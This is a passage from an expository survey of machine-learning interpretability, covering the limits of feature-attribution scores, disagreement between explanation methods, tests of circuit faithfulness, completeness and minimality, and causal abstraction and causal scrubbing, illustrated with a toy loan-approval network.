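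Even with one feature, a complete score doesn't show how changing the feature would affect the output. Suppose a model uses only income, and gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval and the baseline applicant a 20% chance. Completeness requires the score for income to be the difference, 0.4. But the model's output could be rising at the applicant's income, or it could be falling after a peak at a lower income. A small raise would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second, but the score is 0.4 in both.

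The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever the behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the class includes every model that continues it outside with two linear pieces. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this for behaviour that is itself piecewise linear.

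A user now has to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the feature scores alone. Let the specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right over all the rising models, and the sensitivity the lowest chance over all the falling ones. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have identical scores. If the user answers "falling" with probability p on seeing those scores, the chance of being right is 1 − p for the first model and p for the second.

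### What the scores can still support

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods may do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the answers by rerunning the networks with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. The results for integrated gradients also depended on the choice of baseline, and the researchers saw no way to know the right one in advance.

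A better defence is that these tests use Shapley values for the wrong question. Shapley values divide up the difference from a baseline, and nobody should expect them to give the slope near the applicant. This seems right, but people do use them for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that took near-zero Shapley values to show that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

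The scores also become more useful if we know the model is simple. In a model that adds up separate functions of its features, SHAP recovers exactly how far each feature's contribution is from its average. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation gives us any information about the model beyond the prediction itself. They call an explanation informative if knowing it narrows the set of possible models, as measured by how well the remaining models can fit random labels. SHAP is informative for decision trees with a fixed depth limit but not for trees without one. It is not informative even for additive models if their parts can be arbitrarily deep trees, because one applicant's contributions then give no information about another's.

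For questions about changes to the input, the alternative is to make the changes and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, though the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The loan network needs only eight runs. In the paper's example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's response to a 5% change in ten features at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

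In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare feature scores to statistics such as the mean, which summarise something large in a few numbers. Such a summary is useful only when people know which question it answers. Bordt and colleagues think this is unclear for feature scores, since methods that are all said to measure importance give very different results.

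### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. 22 of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all said that numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

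Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. On a dataset about criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

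The researchers then asked another group of 25 people how they handled such conflicts. Fourteen had met them in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb (such as a favourite method), five had no way of deciding, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. When shown conflicting explanations, participants often chose the one that matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor test, because one reason to explain a model is to find out whether it does something unexpected.

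Later measurements show that the problem persists:

- *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a form of integrated gradients to rank written explanations for 10,880 questions. The two methods chose the same top explanation only about 20% of the time.
- *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for credit-risk models, but the feature that LIME put first, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP.
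- Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, compared SHAP with a new method on a 30-year-old patient's predicted risk of diabetes. Age raised the risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to the new method.

Some of these conflicts arise even though neither method is wrong. Rawal and colleagues' method measures how much knowing the patient's age helps predict the model's output, whereas SHAP measures how the output changes when the age changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share choices such as the baseline and how they alter inputs. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods handle features that interact or depend on one another, and reduces them by explaining regions of the input space separately. For example, the decision is the same for all loan applicants with a guarantor, so the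 methods agree within that group.

Comparing methods can expose a fault in one method's calculations, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because methods that share a baseline also share whatever is misleading about it. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree exactly about the loan network's total for (1,1,1). With the baseline (0,0,0) both give the guarantor a score of 1, and with (0,0,1) both give it 0. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods will agree about them, which removes the conflict without showing that either explanation is right.

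### When the model changes

Retraining a model can also make a single method give conflicting scores. Suppose everyone with a high income has a clean record and nobody else does. A network that uses only income and one that uses only the record would then make the same decisions, but the method would give the record a score of zero for the first network and income a score of zero for the second.

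Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that SHAP rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every feature above or below every other, not that the scores add up. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate. That suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data. A refused applicant needs an explanation of the one model that made the decision, which may have used income alone.

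## Testing whether a circuit is faithful, complete and minimal

Feature scores divide an output among the inputs, but they do not show which parts of the network produced it. Researchers look for a circuit made up of those parts. To test a circuit, they ablate everything else in the network and compare the output with the intact network's. In the loan network, the unit h is a circuit for approving (1,1,0), because the score is still 1 and the network still approves when the guarantor's contribution is fixed at 0.

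In larger networks, some researchers find circuits by hand, starting at the output and tracing backwards. Others use a program that prunes the network. One such program, ACDC, tests connections between components by replacing what each one carries with the value from a corrupted input, which lacks the information needed for the task. It deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

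### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit by hand in GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. To get this answer, it is enough to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

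A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

To find the circuit, they replaced what one head sends along a chosen path with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that path mattered. They began with the heads that write directly to the output, then worked backwards through the heads that those depend on. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

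| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following that name |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition using the previous token heads' marks |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
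| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name that they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. Using zeros instead gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on receiving a typical value. The researchers took the averages over sentences with the same wording but three different names. The original sentences all repeat a name, so averages over those would have contained information about the repetition, which the circuit is supposed to detect itself.

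The MLP layers are not part of the circuit, but Wang and colleagues left them all running. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit's 26 heads therefore account for how attention moves the names around, but not for everything the task needs.

### Three criteria

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the components in X are working. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and C \ K is what remains of the circuit after removing a set of components K. Wang and colleagues set three requirements:

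- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K, not containing v, for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The circuit's logit difference differed from the full model's by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This comparison measures a form of behavioural faithfulness, because it compares outputs.

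A faithfulness test cannot reveal a missing part that duplicates one already in the circuit. For the applicant (1,1,1), h alone is a faithful circuit, since the network approves without the guarantor's contribution. But the full network also has the guarantor's connection, which would produce the approval if h failed. The completeness test reveals this omission when K = {h}, because removing h leaves the circuit empty and it refuses, while the rest of the network still approves.

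GPT-2 small has the same kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than they expected, because other heads took over the copying. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training and so favours models that still work without them.

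A smaller circuit of 13 heads, tested for comparison, left out the backup and negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, so it was slightly more faithful than the full circuit. But it failed on completeness, because removing the name movers left it with no head to copy the answer, while the whole model kept 95% of its logit difference with the same heads removed.

The full circuit passed this test, and it also passed when K was any other class of heads or a random set. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time to widen the gap between circuit and model. They found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the best-documented circuit of its time was incomplete by their own standard. The 13-head circuit did about as badly. The sets that produced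 large gaps usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what these sets had in common.

Their minimality test allows for redundancy: a head passes if removing it has an effect after some other set of heads has been removed. Otherwise, neither h nor the guarantor's connection would belong in the circuit for (1,1,1), because removing either one alone changes nothing. All 26 heads passed, but some only barely, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

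Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how to fool the model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by noticing which name occurs twice, repeating Mary's name as well should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, but the experiment could still have shown the prediction to be wrong.

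### A quicker test of completeness

A simpler measure is now common. It ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and asks whether the behaviour disappears. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this version:

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(M \ C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the average logit difference, and m(∅) is its value with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task.

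Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make the verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and not "is". With about 200 MLP neurons they came close to perfect scores on both measures. (Their method for choosing the neurons is also "complete" in the additive sense, that its scores add up from layer to layer. This is a different property.)

The simpler completeness test is the special case of Wang and colleagues' test in which K is the entire circuit. C \ K is then empty and M \ K is everything outside the circuit, so both tests compare the same two quantities. A circuit that passes Wang and colleagues' test for every K must therefore score close to 0 on the simpler test, but a circuit that scores 0 on the simpler test may still fail for another K.

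The two tests can disagree. Suppose the loan network had a second unit, h′, identical to h, and let the circuit for the applicant (1,1,0) be the inputs A and B and the unit h. On its own, this circuit gives a score of 1 and approves. If we ablate the whole circuit, h′ receives nothing from A and B, so the network refuses and the circuit gets a perfect 0 on the quick test. But if we remove only h from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit refuses while the network still approves through h′. The quick test misses this backup because ablating the whole circuit also cuts off the inputs to h′.

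The 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small might well pass the quick test, because ablating it also removes the S-inhibition heads. Without them, the backup name movers would probably no longer receive the information about which name to copy.

Researchers may call a circuit complete on the basis of either test, so it matters which one they used. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's standards as still evolving and propose a unified evaluation framework.

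### A circuit that outperforms its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how a model learns a new labelling scheme from its prompt. The prompt contains up to a dozen short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" might be labelled "bar", and a sentence about a pleasant evening "foo". The model then has to label a new sentence.

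In Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, one group of heads writes the type of each sentence onto the label after it. For a new sentence, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels of sentences of the same type and copy those labels. About two dozen "brake" heads make the most recent label less likely, which corrects a bias towards recent examples.

Gao and Gao measured performance by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. At the position where the model answers, they kept the circuit's heads and the late MLP layers and replaced the output of every other head. The rest of the prompt ran normally, so their test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

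The circuit, with 79 heads, kept about 60% of the margin. Specifically, when the replacement values came from other prompts with the same pair of labels, the margin fell by 0.28 nats from 0.55 for labels like "foo", and by 0.47 nats from 1.14 for rarer made-up words. Random sets of about as many heads lost nearly all of the margin.

Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that they had found using real words, such as "animal" and "food", as labels. The resulting circuit of 189 heads beat the intact model on the made-up labels by 0.89 and 1.26 nats, and its margin was more than twice the model's. It did better because the late heads still outside the circuit suppress the right answer on balance, so ablating them strengthens that answer.

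They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, which seems too generous. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the absolute difference between the circuit's margin and the model's, so exceeding the model's margin is as much an error as falling short of it. By that standard, the 189-head circuit, which exceeds the model's margin by 0.89 nats, is less faithful than the 79-head circuit, which is off by 0.28 nats. The larger circuit also omits components that reduce the margin in the full model, and an explanation of that margin should include them.

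A circuit's performance is a reasonable measure of how closely it imitates the model only while it does worse than the model. Once it does better, a higher score means a poorer match. One remedy is to compare the full set of output probabilities, as ACDC does when it decides which connections to delete. A circuit's average margin can also match the model's because two errors cancel, one from leaving out heads that raise the margin and the other from leaving out heads that lower it. This may partly explain why the 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, which left out heads of both kinds, came closer to the model's margin than the 26-head circuit did.

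The problem with minimality is that no single reader or brake is necessary. Removing any one head had an effect of at most 0.14 nats. Gao and Gao explain this by showing that no head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so it takes at least seven heads to produce a margin of 1.3 nats. They did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the test, in which a head may become necessary after others are removed.

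### Replacement values and connections

The replacement values affect the result as much as the choice of heads does. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, keeping their named heads preserved none of the margin, and neither did keeping random heads or no heads. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over similar prompts, and the late layers could not process them correctly. Averages over similar prompts can also mislead. In an early version of the test, the researchers mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which changed some results by up to a nat.

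Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared three kinds of replacement on a copying task. The model sees a series of unrelated words, then the first few again, and has to give the word that followed them the first time. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words that varied in how often they appeared in the training data. They took the connections common to all frequencies as a core, then added connections that ACDC had selected for only one frequency and measured the rise in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

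| Model | Values from a corrupted input | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.304 | 0.401 | 0.127 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.450 | 0.361 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.756 | 0.141 | 0.004 |

Under zero ablation, the three larger models' accuracy fell to near chance, so the test could hardly distinguish useful connections from useless ones. Someone who used only zero ablation on Pythia-1.4b might have dismissed connections that raise accuracy by 0.76 under another ablation.

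The result also depends on whether the test keeps individual connections or whole components. ACDC selects individual connections, but most studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those ACDC rejected. For the core in Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy from about 0.12 to about 0.97, but the tested circuit was much larger than the one in the diagram. Across the five models, the increase in accuracy ranged from 0.22 to 0.85.

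### Different inputs and different runs

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. The circuits differed somewhat more between frequencies than within one. Yet connections selected for only one frequency improved accuracy on words of other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on words of that frequency. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently, and they warn against inferring different mechanisms from different circuit diagrams. As a check, they trained small transformers that did use two separate mechanisms, and the same procedure detected them.

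Changing the form of the sentence has a stronger effect. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence testing subject-verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be phrased in countless ways.

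Overlap figures alone cannot show whether a difference between circuits matters, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few connections in common can work equally well. Wu and colleagues report one case where the difference did matter. When they activated a circuit that promotes plural verbs in one sentence while the model processed another, the model became more likely to use a singular verb.

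Even with the same kind of input, repeated runs can select different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each model and word frequency, with fresh examples each time. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs. But when they tested a circuit on the examples from another run, its accuracy barely changed in any model.

These circuits also did very well on a version of the quick completeness test. Ablating the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0 for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 0.44% for the other six. If several different circuits each appear to contain everything the model needs, the test does not identify a unique mechanism. As in the example with h and h′, the circuits probably share a core, so ablating any of them disables the alternatives too.

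Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the discovery several times and keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A better scoring method can also help. The widely used EAP-IG scores connections with integrated gradients. It divides the change from a corrupted input to the original into K equal steps and gives an activation a the score

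[(a_K − a₀) / K] × Σₖ gₖ

where gₖ is the gradient of the output with respect to a at step k. This treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, uses the actual changes:

Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose the gradient is 1 for the first nine of ten steps and 0 for the last, and an activation changes only during the last step. EAP-IG gives the activation a score of nine tenths of its total change, although that change had no effect on the output, while CEAP gives it a score of 0. In tests on four models, the circuits CEAP found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

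Some of the variation comes from the faithfulness ratio. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect on an input by the model's effect, and define unfaithfulness as the ratio's distance from 1. If the model's effect is 2 and the circuit's is 2.2, the unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.21, the gap is still 0.2, but the unfaithfulness is 20. For one sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 as they added more connections. They found that extreme values usually came from inputs on which the model's effect was close to zero, and did not mean that the circuit had failed badly.

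### Circuits with proofs

The tests so far use a finite list of inputs and replacement values, and a circuit might fail on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two guarantees that cover every point in a continuous region Z, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph. Let f be the model, f_C the circuit, α the values given to everything outside the circuit, and δ the largest acceptable error. A circuit is input-robust, for a fixed α, if

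‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in Z

It is patching-robust on a reference input x if

‖f_C(x | α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the rest of the model can produce on inputs in Z

The second guarantee covers all the values that could arise in the region, which addresses the problem of choosing replacement values. It is the circuit counterpart of a sufficient set of features, which determines the output whatever values the other features take.

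To check a guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network and give it to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. They used image models that are standard for testing verifiers. Circuits found by sampling stopped being faithful under even tiny changes to the input, while the new method produced circuits with proofs of faithfulness. These guarantees cover only the circuit's output, so separate tests are needed to find out what each component computes.

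Hadad and colleagues also define four kinds of minimality, from weakest to strongest. They illustrate them with a network of six components that take two bits, x₁ and x₂. The output is the XOR of the components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

where ⊕ stands for XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it always outputs x₂ too.

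| Minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The first example still contains v₆, which does nothing. In the second, removing v₂ alone or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which is enough. The third has no unnecessary components but is twice as large as the fourth.

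Circuits that meet a stronger standard of minimality take more computation to find. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Trying to remove each component, and repeating until none can be removed, gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks may grow with the square of the network's size. Each check may itself take a lot of computation if it uses a verifier.

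If adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful, then every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal, including the one the search finds. As with global sets of features, if we can't remove any single component without making the circuit unfaithful, we can't remove any group either.

Adding heads to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In Gao and Gao's experiment, the 79-head circuit is faithful if we accept an error of 0.5 nats, but adding the other 110 heads makes it unfaithful.

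None of the four kinds of minimality requires a circuit to include a backup route. For the applicant (1,1,1), the network approves through h for any value between 0 and 1 on the guarantor's connection, so h alone is a patching-robust and cardinally minimal circuit for the decision. But it fails Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because the network still approves when h is removed. A circuit that included both routes would fail all four minimality requirements, because neither route is necessary while the other works. When a network has redundant parts, researchers therefore have to choose between the smallest circuit that could produce the behaviour and a larger one that includes everything the network could use.

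## Whether the network runs the proposed algorithm or another that fits as well

Two people can agree on which parts of a network produce a behaviour and still disagree about what those parts compute. The loan rule, for example, can be worked out in two ways:

- Algorithm 1 computes "A and B", then approves if that is true or there is a guarantor: (A and B) or C.
- Algorithm 2 computes "A or C" and "B or C", then approves if both are true: (A or C) and (B or C).

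The two algorithms give the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant, so nobody can tell them apart by their inputs and outputs alone. But their intermediate values differ. For the applicant (1,0,0), one algorithm gets 0 for "A and B", while the other gets 1 for "A or C" and 0 for "B or C".

The loan network runs algorithm 1, with h as "A and B". A different network, which also approves at a score of 1, runs algorithm 2:

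u = max(0, 1 − A − C)

v = max(0, 1 − B − C)

score = 1 − u − v

Here u is 0 exactly when "A or C" is true, and v is 0 exactly when "B or C" is true. We know which algorithm each network runs because we set the weights by hand. With a trained network, we have to propose an algorithm and then test whether the network runs it.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the algorithm as two systems of causes and effects. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the same change should have the same effect in both. The usual change is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching carried out on both sides:

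1. Pair each intermediate value of the algorithm with the units that should carry it.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace one intermediate value with the value it has on the source.
4. Run the network on the base, but give the paired units the activations they have on the source.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many bases and sources.

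The share of cases in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = Pr[N(b; V ← s) = G(b; X ← s)]

N is the network, G is the algorithm, b is the base and s is the source. V ← s means that the units V take their activations from s, and X ← s means that the algorithm takes its value X from s.

Suppose we pair h with "A and B" and take (1,1,0) as the base and (0,1,0) as the source. "A and B" is 0 for the source, so the swap changes algorithm 1's output from 1 to 0. In the network, h is also 0 for the source, so the swap lowers the score from 1 to 0 and the network refuses. The two outputs match, as they do for all 64 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 1.

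A single agreement is weak evidence. This swap would also have agreed if we had paired h with "A or C" from algorithm 2, since (0,1,0) has neither a high income nor a guarantor. But that pairing fails on other swaps. With (0,0,1) as the base and (0,0,0) as the source, algorithm 2 switches to a refusal, but the network still approves because of the guarantor. The pairing agrees in 44 of the 64 combinations, an IIA of 0.69.

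No other pairing makes algorithm 2 fit the loan network. Besides its inputs, the network has only h and the guarantor's contribution, and both are 0 for (1,0,0) and for (0,0,0). "A or C" is 1 for the first applicant and 0 for the second, so the two values don't carry the information that algorithm 2 needs. In the other network, u and v are both 0 for (1,1,0) and for (0,0,1), so they don't carry "A and B", which is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If we find "A and B" in a network and every swap agrees, we therefore learn that the network computes this value and uses it as algorithm 1 does, which the eight decisions alone can't show.

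The full condition for causal abstraction is stricter than a perfect IIA, because it compares all the algorithm's values and not only its output:

τ(S(N, i)) = S(G, ω(i)) for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm

S(N, i) stands for all the values in the network after intervention i. The function τ translates them into the algorithm's values, and ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

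Often no single unit carries a value. Geiger and colleagues give the example of two units that hold mixtures of x₁ and x₂:

y₁ = x₁ cos 20° + x₂ sin 20°

y₂ = x₂ cos 20° − x₁ sin 20°

Neither unit holds x₁, but turning the axes back by 20° recovers both values exactly, and researchers can then swap one without changing the other. Distributed alignment search looks for a suitable rotation by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks. In one task, a network sees two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and compares the two results. Researchers can't tell from a trained network's weights whether it does this, but the algorithm fitted after the method learned a rotation.

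Researchers still have to think of the right algorithm before they can test it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test only wrong candidates can miss the network's real structure.

### Replacing everything the hypothesis allows

In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a second test, described in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. It changes only the network. If a part represents nothing but "A and B", then its activations on any two inputs with the same value of "A and B" should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains:

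1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of intermediate values, and match each value to a part of the network.
2. Pick a reference input at random and start from the output.
3. For each part that feeds the output and matters according to the hypothesis, pick a random input on which its intermediate value is the same as on the reference input. Compute the part from that input, treating it as the new reference and repeating the step for the parts further back.
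4. Give the parts that do not matter their activations on a random input.
5. Compute the output, and average the performance over many reference inputs.

If f measures performance, a correct hypothesis should satisfy

E[f(scrubbed network)] = E[f(network)]

If the hypothesis is that h carries "A and B", no permitted replacement changes a decision. For example, when the reference is (1,1,0), we may take h from (1,1,1) and the guarantor's contribution from (0,0,0). The score is still 1 and the network still approves.

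Now suppose the hypothesis is that h carries "A or C" and the guarantor's connection carries "B or C". For the same reference, we may take h from (0,0,1) and the guarantor's contribution from (0,1,0), and both are 0. The network then refuses an applicant it should approve. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the scrubbed network gets 53 in 72 decisions right, or about 74%.

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built a program that adds four digits from left to right and used causal scrubbing to test hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. Every order gives the same total, but the partial sums differ. Swapping the first two digits leaves the partial sums unchanged, and the hypothesis with that swap passed. Scrubbing introduced more error the further a hypothesis departed from the real order. The test can therefore distinguish between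 algorithms that always give the same answer.

Redwood's own hypotheses about trained networks did less well. On Redwood's scale, 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance after the correct answers are shuffled. One small transformer judged whether a string of brackets was balanced. Redwood mainly claimed that two attention heads check that the string opens with "(" and has equal numbers of "(" and ")", while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The model scored 88% when Redwood added an account of how the first two heads get their information, and 84% when it instead added one for the third head. With both accounts, the model scored 72%, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements.

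The second model had two attention layers and contained induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. A hypothesis close to that description recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood raised this to 86% by adding detail, for instance by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one. The standard description had left out most of what mattered for performance, and an ablation showing only that the heads were important would not have revealed this.

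### Wrong hypotheses that keep all the performance

Scrubbing can change what a network computes without changing its average performance. Scheurer and colleagues give an example with two bits, where the right answer is their XOR. The model returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, so the model returns a random bit and is still right half the time. The hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance, although it is wrong about which bit the model uses.

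This can also happen when the model is better than chance. In another example, the task is to add a list of numbers whose last number is always +1 or −1. The model adds them all correctly and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number at random. The error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time and rises to 4 a quarter of the time, so the average error is still 2.

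Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would expose both mistakes. One reply to their post defends averages, arguing that a model's outputs contain random noise and that an input-by-input comparison penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce it. That is a fair reason to use averages when explaining average performance, but someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs should not accept errors that cancel out. Another suggestion in the same discussion is to choose, from all the replacements a hypothesis permits, those under which it performs worst.

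A hypothesis can also pass because it is vague. "This part computes (A and B) or C" passes for both of our networks if we treat everything between input and output as one part. The hypothesis is true of both, but it leaves out how either one computes the result. Scheurer and colleagues similarly point out that "this part sorts a list" fits any sorting method. One of the developers of causal scrubbing replied that a hypothesis which breaks a sorting method into its steps would fail on a model that used a different method. Both are right, so researchers should state the steps they want to test.

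### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

Erik Jenner and colleagues compared causal scrubbing and interchange interventions with a third test, which checks one step at a time. If p stands for the values that feed part j of the network, the third test requires

τ(Nⱼ(p)) = Gⱼ(τ(p))

In words, computing the next value in the network and translating it must give the same result as translating first and computing the next value in the algorithm. Jenner and colleagues found hypotheses that separate the three tests:

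| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange accuracy | Step-by-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part matters and stores everything it receives | passes | fails | fails |
| An invented mechanism exists but never affects the output | passes | passes | fails |
| Only one of two identical mechanisms exists, where the network averages both | fails | fails | often passes |

The first hypothesis passes causal scrubbing because it permits no replacements. If every part stores everything, no two different inputs are interchangeable. The second passes both tests that measure only the output. The step-by-step check often misses the duplicate mechanism that the third omits, because every step the third includes is correct.

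Causal scrubbing can also be stricter than interchange interventions. When one part feeds two later parts, scrubbing may give each of them a value from a different input, while an interchange intervention gives both the same value. Scrubbing therefore creates combinations of activations that interchange interventions cannot, and a hypothesis may fail on them. But the computing time scrubbing needs can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

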